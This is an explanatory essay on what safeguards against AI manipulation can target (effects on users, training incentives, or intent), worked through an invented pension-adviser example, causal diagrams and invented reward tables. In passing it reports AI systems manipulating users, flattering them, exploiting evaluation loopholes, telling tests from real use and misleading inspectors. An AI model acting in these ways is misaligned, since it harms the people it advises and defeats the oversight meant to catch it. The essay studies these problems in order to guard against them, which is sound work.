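# Which Anti-Manipulation Target Remains Workable for Superhumanly Persuasive AI

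## What a safeguard against manipulation can target

AI systems that talk with people can change what those people believe, buy and vote for. Much of that influence is harmless or useful, as when a tutor corrects a pupil's mistake. Some of it exploits fear, haste or misplaced trust, and researchers, companies and lawmakers have looked for ways to prevent it. Any safeguard needs a target, meaning something to measure and limit. One target is the system's effect on its users' beliefs, decisions and welfare. Another is whether the training process rewards the system for influencing people. A third is whether the finished system acts in order to influence people in ways that its makers or the law forbid. All three targets become harder to apply as systems become more persuasive.

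### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is communication that aims to change what a person believes, wants or does. Manipulation is the part of persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from the AI company Google DeepMind. They describe rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that succeed only if they survive the listener's scrutiny, and manipulation as avoiding that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but true statements can also be used to manipulate. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who tries to keep another person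 off a plane by talking about real recent crashes. The distinction is also hard to apply in practice because many conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) concede in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*.

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys philosophers' three main accounts of what makes an influence manipulative. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. But the victim of a guilt trip usually notices it and thinks about it, and a graphic warning about smoking appeals to feelings without obviously manipulating anyone. In the second, manipulation is trickery: the manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does to Othello. This account fits charm and peer pressure badly, because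 they need not fool anyone. In the third, manipulation is pressure short of coercion, which includes a friend's threat to sulk but leaves out trickery. Some philosophers accept either trickery or pressure as sufficient, but they must then explain what the two have in common.

Two cases show why the definition of manipulation matters for safeguards. In the first, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies, and he knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. James gives Jacques rational arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself, and Jacques accepts the arguments and does so. Only James's purpose reveals the manipulation, since the arguments themselves show no sign of it. In the second case, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) describes software that tests several designs for a web page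 and automatically installs the one that sells most. If that design contains a deceptive trick, the page manipulates its visitors even though the owner never intended to trick them. Klenk's criterion is therefore indifference, meaning that an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of showing people good reasons does not explain it.

Definitions written for AI differ over the same point. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, do not require intent, but they exclude mere errors by requiring that the system's objective favour the manipulative behaviour. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts, write that researchers still disagree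 about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### From four axes to three targets

Carroll and colleagues sorted the competing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises its reward, the score that training pushes it to increase. A video recommender rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to draw people into a long series that they keep watching only because they have already spent hours on it. The system may still never learn to do this if it lacks the data, training or capacity. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating its training text, which includes novels and online arguments, so Carroll and colleagues want inspectors to examine the entire training set-up, not just the reward formula.

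In this usage, a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This makes no claim about consciousness or moral status. The definition distinguishes a system that reliably acts on its incentives from one that produces a manipulative sentence by chance. It also differs from the intent a court might look for. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on chatbots, suggests imputing intention to an AI system from the aims of its designers or users, or from its foreseeable effects, but notes that this is more complicated when the system acts autonomously from its designer.

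Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Influence is harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, so judging harm requires a baseline for comparison.

Harm, incentives and intent each give a safeguard something to measure. The incentive and intent targets match the axes of the same name. The effect target replaces harm and covers any change in beliefs, decisions or welfare, because inspectors have to find a change before anyone can argue about whether it was bad. Covertness works poorly as a separate target. Asking people whether they noticed an influence reveals little when even the designers may not understand how the system works, and the question itself can prompt a yes. Noticing an influence also doesn't always help people resist it. Klenk gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with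 the smell of fresh cookies, which may attract buyers even when they know exactly what the agent is doing. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation is hidden by definition, then exposing it ends it, and part of the burden of resisting moves from the manipulator to the victim.

A safeguard could also target the system's words, but a count of manipulative tactics is best treated as evidence about effects or intent, to be weighed with other evidence. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search real transcripts for eight such tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They call the frequency of these tactics *propensity* and distinguish it from *efficacy*, the extent to which conversations change beliefs or behaviour. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Wording alone is also ambiguous. Klenk points out that "you promised to give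 it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and only the speaker's motives or the history of the exchange can settle which.

### A pension adviser

Suppose a pension company offers its customers an AI adviser. After talking with it for half an hour, a fifty-year-old customer moves most of their pension from a stable fund into a riskier one with higher expected returns. We can't tell from this whether the adviser manipulated the customer, because the move may be sensible with fifteen years left before retirement, and a good human adviser might have recommended it.

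An inspector of effects would study whether savers who talked to the adviser switched more often than similar savers who did not, whether they could explain afterwards how much they stood to lose, and whether they regretted the decision a year later. Akbulut and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a smaller scale. Participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a high-risk one. They then either talked to a model instructed to favour one fund or read cards that favoured one, and divided the money again. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows what conversation adds to slanted reading material. It does not show how far either group's choices were from those they would have made with neutral advice.

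An inspector of incentives could in principle work without meeting any savers, by finding out what raised the adviser's score in training. If the company used the fees it earns when customers switch, the adviser was rewarded directly for influencing them. If it used customers' ratings at the end of each chat, the adviser was rewarded for whatever pleased them, including agreeing with their hopes about the stock market. Using scores from pension experts who read the transcripts would remove that problem but create a smaller one, because the adviser would be rewarded for impressing the experts.

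The inspector of intent examines the adviser after training. The inspector tests whether the adviser mentions past market crashes when doing so would keep the saver in the stable fund, and whether it changes its approach to make a switch more likely when the saver mentions a recent bereavement. A plan might also appear in the reasoning text that some models write before they answer, or in the model's internal activity.

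These inspectors can reach different verdicts on the same adviser. If the company trains it to imitate transcripts of its most successful human salespeople, with no reward for switching, an inspector who checks only the reward finds no problem, even though the adviser uses the salespeople's pressure tactics and savers switch in large numbers. If the company instead uses a commission-based reward but trains the adviser too little for it to learn to exploit that reward, the incentive is present but nobody is harmed. An adviser that plots to make a saver switch, but is ignored, fails only on intent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives two cases with identical effects. An AI agent that nudges someone to stand up because of worrying vital signs supports that person's interests, but one that gives the same nudge mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rules may be exploiting them.

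Checking only outcomes can also miss manipulation. If the adviser frightens the saver into the riskier fund and the fund then does well, an inspector who looks only at the balance will approve. Akbulut and colleagues would still count a *process harm*, the damage manipulation does by subverting someone's judgement, which they distinguish from an *outcome harm* such as lost savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. An effect target can meet this objection, but only if inspectors measure how well savers reasoned as well as how they fared.

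### What "superhumanly persuasive" means

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers. The lowest is the median human. The second is the median professional at their own work, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The third is peak human ability, such as Bill Clinton's in face-to-face politics or Henry Kissinger's and Zhou Enlai's in diplomacy. The highest is superhuman persuasion, which Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, describes as meaningfully better than the peak human on several important dimensions. Beating professionals in one kind of short chat would not qualify. Linch places the systems of mid-2026 between expert and peak human in laboratory conversations, and between median and professional human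 in the wider world.

Superhuman persuasion in Linch's sense does not require hypnosis or "cognitive exploits" that would hijack a person's thinking as malicious code hijacks a program. A superhuman pension adviser might remember five years of conversations, choose the true facts that weigh most with this saver, raise the subject when the saver is receptive, and mention that colleagues have already switched. A gifted human could have written any one of its messages, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time may find nothing odd.

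Linch's idea of persuasion covers all of this, including relationships, attention and beliefs about what other people think. It also covers what Linch calls *metastrategic* persuasion, where the optimisation for influence happens a level above the system itself. The usual example is sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users and agreeing with them. A sycophantic adviser may have no plan to change the saver's mind, so an inspector who looks for intent could clear it. Examining the incentives would have a good chance of revealing the cause.

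### Four tests of a workable target

Whether a target remains workable against such a system depends on four tests.

1. Inspectors can define it. Two of them with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who train a model to be truthful must first define truth, and that those who monitor for manipulation must define manipulation.

2. Inspectors can check it before harm is done. The saver may learn only at retirement that the switch was a mistake. Ethics limits what experiments can reveal earlier: Akbulut and colleagues could not defensibly inflict real harm on their participants, and measured changes of belief and small commitments of money instead.

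3. It is hard to game. A company may want a pass more than it wants a safe product, and the system itself may learn to satisfy the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Training for truthful outputs can also backfire, by rewarding deception too subtle for the graders to catch.

4. It still informs when the system knows more than its inspectors. If the adviser understands both markets and the saver better than any reviewer does, no reviewer can reliably grade its advice. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may represent the world in concepts unlike human ones, so that its planning might not look like planning to change anyone's mind, even where that is the result.

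### The dispute

People disagree about the right target because each one depends on something that greater capability may remove. Effects are a natural first choice, since the safeguard exists to protect people. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, wants stricter standards for AI than people ordinarily apply to one another, and characterises manipulation by where a statement leads its audience, which requires no theory of the machine's mind. But measuring effects requires a baseline, and once everyone consults an AI, it will be hard to find savers whom none has influenced. Incentives can be inspected before anyone gets hurt, provided that somebody understands the training, but they change with the system's ability. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system with little power over people gains little by trying to change them, whereas one that can change them easily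 will often have reason to, because its reward usually depends on human actions at some point. The same training scheme could thus be safe for a weak persuader and unsafe for a strong one. Intent comes closest to what seems wrong in James's conversation with Jacques, and an inspector who could read it would not need to know which pension fund is better. But the inspector needs a way to read the model, and a system skilled enough to mislead the saver may be able to mislead the inspector too.

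## Measuring effects: the problem of what to compare with

An effect is the difference between what happened and some alternative, so an effect target depends on which alternative the inspectors choose. The choice can matter a lot, as in this invented example for the pension adviser. Before the conversation, the saver holds 40% of the pension in the riskier fund. Without any AI, the saver would have moved to 45% over the same period, perhaps because colleagues were talking about shares. A skilled human adviser would have persuaded the saver to hold 55%. With all relevant information and a few weeks to think, the saver would have chosen 60%. After talking with the AI adviser, the saver holds 75%.

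| Baseline | Risky share (invented) | Measured effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The saver's earlier choice | 40% | 35 points |
| The saver without AI | 45% | 30 points |
| The saver after a skilled human adviser | 55% | 20 points |
| The saver after informed reflection | 60% | 15 points |
| The truth | no single figure | depends on the claim |
| The saver's own view a year later | 75%, if content | 0 points |

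Suppose a regulator lets advisers move customers by up to 25 points. This adviser breaks the rule if the regulator compares with the saver's earlier choice or with a world without AI, but not if it compares with a human adviser or with informed reflection. Inspectors can record the saver's choices before and after the advice and ask the saver a year later, but they have to estimate the 45%, the 55% and the 60%.

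### The person's earlier state

The easiest baseline to measure is the saver's belief before the conversation, which doesn't require estimating what would have happened otherwise. Akbulut and colleagues measured this kind of baseline by asking participants to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before they read or discussed anything. This works well for one short conversation, since little else happens to a person in half an hour.

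Comparing people with their starting point works badly over months, because people change without anyone manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues point out that many changes are welcome, as when a news recommender keeps its readers informed. Penalising a system for every departure from the starting point can also teach it to obstruct other people. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with simple simulated agents in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that loses points for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt, because nobody can restore an eaten meal. It could have reached its own goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. A pension adviser trained on the same principle would have an incentive to talk savers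 out of ideas they had read in a newspaper.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a related danger called reward lock-in. Its example is a therapy chatbot that developers train to satisfy a patient's initial preferences. If the patient initially endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would later question them.

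Constant contact with AI also leaves no starting point free of its influence to compare with. Someone who has used an assistant for five years formed most of their recent beliefs after they started using it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* warns that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. If the adviser moves the saver two points a month, each monthly check will show almost no change, but the saver will have moved the full 35 points in about a year and a half.

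### The person without AI

Comparing with the saver who never met an AI removes the influence of the colleagues and leaves the 30 points that the adviser caused. Medical trials use the same logic. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues turn it into a formal definition of influence. Let θ stand for a person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, and let π stand for the AI system's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The system influences the person if

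P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop),

where H is the number of time steps and π_noop is a policy of always doing nothing. In words, the person's preferences would probably have developed differently if the system had stayed idle. The definition covers good and bad influence alike.

Researchers can't observe the same person with both an idle system and an active one, so they have to estimate one of the two outcomes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) attempts this for systems that choose what people see in a feed. The goal is to estimate *natural preference shifts*, meaning how a person's preferences would change if they had access to all content and could take it all in. Nobody can take in all content, so the paper uses a recommender that shows items at random as a substitute. A random feed still affects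 people, but no algorithm chooses the direction of the effect.

The estimate starts from records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. A model learns from these records to infer users' changing preferences, using an assumed rule that links preferences to choices. The researchers then run the model forward with a random feed, predicting a choice, adding it to the history and predicting the next. To judge a new recommender, they score the items users pick under it twice, once by the preferences users have developed with that recommender and once by the preferences they would have developed with the random feed. A large gap between the scores means users like what they get mainly because the recommender has changed their preferences.

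In simulation, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences it had produced in users, but −1.09 when judged by their natural preferences. The researchers then added penalties for recommending items that users would not have liked under their natural or initial preferences. The first score fell to 5.28 and the second rose to 4.57, so engagement dropped somewhat, but users' satisfaction depended far less on changes in their tastes.

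This is a proof of concept with simulated users, in a setting where the recommender could gain by changing them. When the learned model was used in place of the users' true preferences, the unpenalised recommender scored 2.05 instead of −1.09. The penalised system still ranked higher, so the model could help a company choose between two designs. But a regulator who required a score above zero would have wrongly approved the unpenalised recommender.

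"Without the system" can also mean several things. Carroll and colleagues (2023) ask whether it means a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. For the saver, it might mean a leaflet, a general-purpose chatbot or never thinking about the pension. Natural changes are also not always good. Users might have grown more polarised if left alone, and an inspector who treats that path as safe has implicitly taken a political position.

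Training a system to stay near this baseline gives it an incentive to undo its own useful work, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent keeps losing points while the vase is whole. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. An adviser that corrects a saver's mistake about fees would likewise have a reason to restore the mistake afterwards. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but inspectors must then forecast the action's delayed effects. Otherwise, a doubt that the adviser plants today will be part of the baseline by the time the saver acts on it, and its effect won't be counted.

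Despite these problems, Google has adopted the comparison. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, counts the "additional" harm a model could cause, which a footnote defines as relative to "a baseline without generative AI". This fixed baseline is useful because a long series of small increases could pass unnoticed if a company compared each model only with the previous one. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can do. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a rival's is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Because that comparison moves with the market, every developer could truthfully report a small addition while the industry as a whole became far more persuasive.

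In 2021 almost everyone lived without generative AI, but that baseline is becoming harder to observe. Researchers can still find people who never use chatbots, but these people probably differ from users in other ways, and they read articles and hear opinions that AI helped to shape. A control group that talks to no AI is still a fair approximation of the baseline when the study concerns a half-hour conversation about an unfamiliar fund, but probably already a worse one when it concerns a population's political views.

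### A skilled human persuader

A regulator might instead accept any effect a competent human adviser could achieve and count only the excess, which is 20 points in the example. Societies have long experience deciding how hard a salesperson may push, and researchers can hire human persuaders for the comparison.

The result then depends on which human they hire for comparison. If a salesperson on commission would have moved the saver to 80%, an AI that moves the saver to 75% looks restrained. Even matching human conduct may not be enough. Tarsney argues that people tolerate mild deception from one another partly because their roughly equal abilities limit the damage. For example, a carmaker may advertise a safety award and leave out a rival's award from a more credible body. Buyers have learned to allow for such omissions, but they have had no practice doing so with a superhuman persuader.

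Once AI out-persuades every human, this baseline also stops distinguishing good influence from bad. An AI adviser that frightens people and one that explains compound interest better than any teacher will both exceed it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because either kind of influence can change beliefs. Human advisers also increasingly have their own AI tools, so the human baseline may soon include the AI influence that inspectors want to measure.

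### The truth

True answers are the same for every saver and do not change as AI spreads. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, proposes truthfulness standards, including one that would forbid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Inspectors could hold the pension adviser to such a standard on fees, tax rules and how far the riskier fund fell in past crashes. They could not use it to find the correct share to put in that fund, which depends on future markets and on how much the saver minds a loss.

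Selective truths can also mislead. To catch them, *Truthful AI* suggests *truthfulness amplification*, in which the user asks a truthful system further questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its last statement misleading. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, considers this promising, both for users and as a training method. Tarsney calls it useful but insufficient. People who receive an advertisement or a political message often can't ask questions, and a capable system might discourage the right questions by building unwarranted trust, or answer them misleadingly without saying anything false.

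Someone also has to decide what is true. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* warns that biased judges give a model a perverse training signal, which could make it more sycophantic. The risk grows when the model knows more than the judge. If experts give low scores to every market forecast they disagree with, the model learns to repeat what the experts already believe.

A bad outcome doesn't prove manipulation, just as a good one doesn't rule it out. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* gives the example of someone who accepts good reasons for serving a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The meal harms the child, but nobody exploited anyone's reasoning.

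### What the person would conclude on reflection

Tarsney rejects truth as the standard for a different reason. If inspectors judge a system only by whether people end up with justified beliefs, the system might hide evidence about vaccine side effects so that people keep believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Most people would call that deception. Developers or regulators would also have to decide what others ought to believe and value in order to tell benign paternalism from malign manipulation.

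Tarsney instead compares a statement's effects with what its audience would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from what they would endorse under those conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to do the same to their behaviour. Conditions are semi-ideal when a person has been presented with all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and has had enough time for the difficulty of the question. Tarsney doesn't assume that people then reason well or draw the right conclusions, because he wants researchers to be able to approximate the conditions with real people and observe the results. "Endorse" means approve as appropriate for one's actual situation. For example, a fully informed saver has no reason to gather more information but may still think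 that their uninformed self should.

The pension example illustrates a difficulty with this test. The saver began at 40%, 20 points below the considered choice of 60%, and finished at 75%, 15 points above it. Measured from the starting point, the adviser brought the saver closer to the considered choice. For choices, though, Tarsney compares the result with what the person would have chosen if the speaker had said nothing. If that is 45%, the saver ends up 15 points off with or without the adviser. The verdict then depends on whether the saver, on reflection, considers too much risk worse than too little. An adviser could thus overshoot considerably without counting as manipulative. A regulator who objects to that result has to limit the overshoot separately, which means choosing a measure of distance as well as a baseline.

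Tarsney says a proper evaluation would compare people's initial beliefs, their beliefs after using the system and the beliefs they endorse under near-semi-ideal conditions, across many people and questions. He estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, while developers can produce modified versions cheaply. He therefore wants AI systems to do part of the assessment, after learning from the results of careful human inquiry.

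Greater capability creates two further problems. First, no saver could read all the public information about pensions in a few weeks, so someone, often an AI, will have to select and arrange it, and whoever controls the selection can influence the saver's reflection. Second, the standard covers only public information. An adviser with a better forecast than anything in print might lead savers away from the conclusions they would draw from published material, and so fail the test because its forecast was more accurate.

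Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to behavioural definitions like Tarsney's on other grounds. Such definitions include simple and less dangerous cases, such as a system that misleads without any strategy, and they give researchers little guidance on which internal mechanisms to look for. Berger would reserve the term *strategic deception* for a system that represents a claim as false, wants its audience to believe it and expects its behaviour to have that effect. "Wants" and "represents" here describe how a state guides behaviour, and do not imply human-like thought. Tarsney answers that a system able to talk people into a harmful purchase is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. That seems right for deciding whether to restrict a system whose effects are known. Berger's point matters more for prediction, since a system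 with a strategy may mislead people in situations that no one has measured. Tarsney allows in a footnote that intent might matter in this way.

### What the person later endorses

The inspector could ask the saver a year later. This respects the saver's authority over their own life and requires no experts. In a 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking both before and after. For example, a social network could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The earlier answer is the better safeguard because the system has had less opportunity to influence it.

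A good persuader can change the person who later judges its influence. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do better by easing her worries about her health than by improving her diet. Alice would then eat badly but feel content, and she would approve of the assistant even though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

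One model adapts a standard mathematical description of sequential decisions so that how a person scores outcomes can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and his first exposure counts for −100. It also turns him into a believer, after which each exposure counts for +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps. If only his final judgement counts, one exposure is enough for a positive score.

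If the conspiracy theories in Bob's case were music lessons for a reluctant child, the same numbers could describe a good education. The numbers therefore don't show that Bob's original preferences should decide, and Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematical structure may not reveal which preferences should. They also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him miserable.

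They compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, including the person's initial preferences, the final ones, those that would have developed naturally and an idealised set. Each rule could either reward objectionable influence or prohibit almost all influence. The most cautious rule requires every version of the person to consider the system at least as good as an idle one. Formally, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every state θ the person could reach, where EU_θ is the expected value by the standards of the person in that state, π is the system's policy and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The saver who preferred 40% and the saver who now prefers 75% might both be glad that the adviser explained the fees, but they would probably disagree about the switch, so the adviser could not recommend it. In many of the examples, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. The rule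 is defensible for contested matters, but it would prohibit much of what people want from a teacher or a therapist.

### Where a baseline survives

Defenders of the effect target can answer some of this with better experiments. A pension company could give its adviser to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves. That would work even if all of them used other AI systems, because random assignment would spread that use evenly between the groups. The comparison would measure the effect of adding this adviser to a world already full of AI, which is useful for deciding whether to approve it, but not the effect of AI as a whole on savers. Customers with the adviser may also talk to those without it, which makes the measured effect too small, and few people will agree to go without AI for years. Where no untreated group is available, the company can still randomly assign different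 versions of the adviser and see whether one influences people much more than the others, though this will not reveal any bias that the versions share.

Another reply is to focus on questions whose answers people can check without relying on the system under test. For example, testers can ask the saver after the conversation how much the riskier fund charges, or how much it lost in its worst year. A fall in accuracy is evidence against the adviser, however many people use AI. Testers can also use some forecasts, although the outcomes may be known too late to protect the first customers.

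Researchers could also record baselines now, by surveying beliefs and choices in detail while many people still make decisions without AI. These surveys would cost little and might prove useful later, but they would become outdated. If interest rates, tax rules and life expectancy change, the way fifty-year-olds divided their pensions in 2026 will be a poor guide to 2040. Researchers could use a model of how opinions develop, like the one in the 2022 recommender study, to make projections from old records. But these projections would be least reliable in the unfamiliar conditions where inspectors would need them most, and records of past behaviour already reflect the influence of earlier algorithms.

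The effect target therefore works best for matters of fact that outsiders can establish, and for single decisions where a company can randomise access and the person's goals stay fairly stable. For example, outsiders can establish whether a patient understands a drug's side effects, and a company can test whether a new shopping assistant makes people spend more.

Measuring effects is hardest on values, identity and contested politics. An inspector can't look up whether someone should have children, leave a religion or put equality before growth. Views on such questions may form over years, and a control group would soon be exposed to AI's influence through friends and media that use it. The person who could say whether a change was welcome would be judging it after having changed. Inspectors can still test whether an AI leaves voters better or worse informed about the checkable parts of a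 political dispute, such as what a bill contains or how many people are out of work, but they can't derive from those facts how anyone should vote.

The pension decision falls partly into each group. Inspectors can test what the saver knows about fees and past losses, and they can randomise access to the adviser. But the considered choice of 60% also depends on how the saver weighs a comfortable retirement against the fear of losing money, and five years with a very persuasive adviser could change that too.

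## Incentives and intent in causal models

Even a perfect experiment on savers would not show whether training pushed the pension adviser to change savers' minds, or whether the adviser acted in order to change them. Researchers have tried to make both questions precise with diagrams of cause and effect. An inspector can draw such a diagram before any saver uses the system. Drawing it requires no baseline, but designers need one when they try to remove an incentive they have found.

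### Drawing the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to work out which variables a system could gain by controlling. Each diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. A decision node stands for something the system chooses, a utility node for its reward, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe when it chooses.

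Take a pension adviser that the company trains on savers' approval, measured by a rating at the end of each chat. The adviser's reply is the decision node and the rating is the utility node. An arrow runs into the reply from the saver's message, which the adviser reads first, and another runs into the message from the saver's earlier opinions. The reply and the earlier opinions both have arrows to the saver's state of mind after reading, meaning what the saver now believes and feels. That state of mind determines the rating. It also determines how the saver divides the pension, which affects the saver's retirement income years later. For manipulation, the important part is a short path:

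reply → saver's state of mind → rating

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it can use its decision to control that variable and thereby affect its reward. "Instrumental" means that the control is a tool for getting reward. Formally, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the total reward under the optimal policy and U(X_d) is the reward if X took the value that d would give it while everything else stayed the same. Both expectations take into account what the system has observed. In words, the reward would change if the system could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects.

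Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to the reward through X, so inspectors can look for this incentive without any numbers. The saver's state of mind lies on such a path. The earlier opinions do not, because they affect the rating but the reply can't change them. Retirement income doesn't either, because the reply affects it but the rating comes decades too early to reflect it. This adviser may therefore have an incentive to change what savers think, but it has no incentive to raise their retirement income.

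A path in the diagram shows only that the incentive is possible, since its strength depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. An inspector learns more from a missing path, because no choice of numbers can then produce the incentive. Both conclusions depend on the arrows being correct. Everitt and colleagues note that designers already know many of the arrows because they chose the objective and the system's inputs.

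The same analysis works for media recommenders, which choose what people watch or read. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses these diagrams to locate the incentive in such systems, and shows in a simulation that a standard training algorithm can learn to exploit it by shifting users' preferences.

### When manipulation pays

Whether a possible incentive is worth acting on depends on how much reward the action gains and loses. Suppose the company now collects a rating after every turn and trains the adviser to maximise the total. The adviser can unsettle a saver by exaggerating how far the saver's pension has fallen behind other people's. The saver dislikes the message, so the rating for that turn drops by 0.1. But an anxious saver relies more on the adviser and rates each later turn 0.05 higher. Over n later turns, the manipulation adds 0.05n − 0.1 to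 the total. A better persuader might gain 0.2 per later turn instead of 0.05, though all these numbers are invented.

| Later turns | Net reward, gain of 0.05 | Net reward, gain of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.30 |
| 3 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| 10 | +0.40 | +1.90 |

The weaker adviser breaks even after two later turns and comes out ahead after three. The stronger adviser comes out ahead after one. The company has changed only the adviser's skill and kept the reward and the diagram the same.

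Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this in their 2024 paper, for a simplified setting. In that setting, a person can change only once and irreversibly, and the person's preferences at each step determine the reward for that step. If a system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person than from the unchanged one, then over a long enough horizon the best policy is to change the person, because the gains from later steps eventually outweigh any reward lost at first.

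An obvious remedy is to train each reply only on the rating for its own turn. The adviser then gets no credit for later gains, so the manipulation in the example always scores −0.1, whether the later gain is 0.05, 0.2 or 20. This holds at any level of skill, as long as the manipulation still lowers the rating for the turn where it happens. Experiments are needed to check whether it also holds in real training.

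Ignoring later turns does not remove the incentive to flatter if, for example, praising the saver's judgement raises the rating for the same turn by 0.1. A short horizon can even encourage influence that a longer one would discourage. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement today but erodes users' trust, so a recommender trained on long-term engagement would learn to avoid it. They report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

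A company can also reward influence over later turns by accident. Suppose it trains several advisers on single turns and keeps the one whose customers return most often. No individual training run rewards long-term influence, but the selection among advisers does. Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 for recommender systems, which companies repeatedly retrain and adjust while officially optimising only short-term measures.

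### The scaling argument

In the example, manipulation breaks even when the number of later turns equals the initial loss in reward divided by the gain per turn. Better persuasion can raise the gain and reduce the loss, for instance by making the unsettling message less unpleasant to read. Most assistants earn their reward through something people do, such as rating, clicking, buying or coming back, so as persuasion improves, influencing people becomes worthwhile in more training schemes.

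If a regulator tested only whether training contains an incentive to influence users, nearly every product would therefore soon test positive. Nearly every product would already test positive if the regulator looked only for a path in the causal diagram, because savers have to read a reply before they can rate it. That path exists even for an adviser that persuades nobody. A positive result would also be weak evidence of harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of systems that choose the order of maths exercises, which have an incentive to change what pupils believe and would be useless without it.

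Defenders of the incentive target can reply that designers choose the reward and can often remove the path. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender rewarded for clicks may gain by making users more emotional, because their clicks could then be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that changing the real user would earn it nothing. The prediction has to describe the user as they were before the recommender influenced them. Designers might achieve this by training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

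### Path-specific objectives

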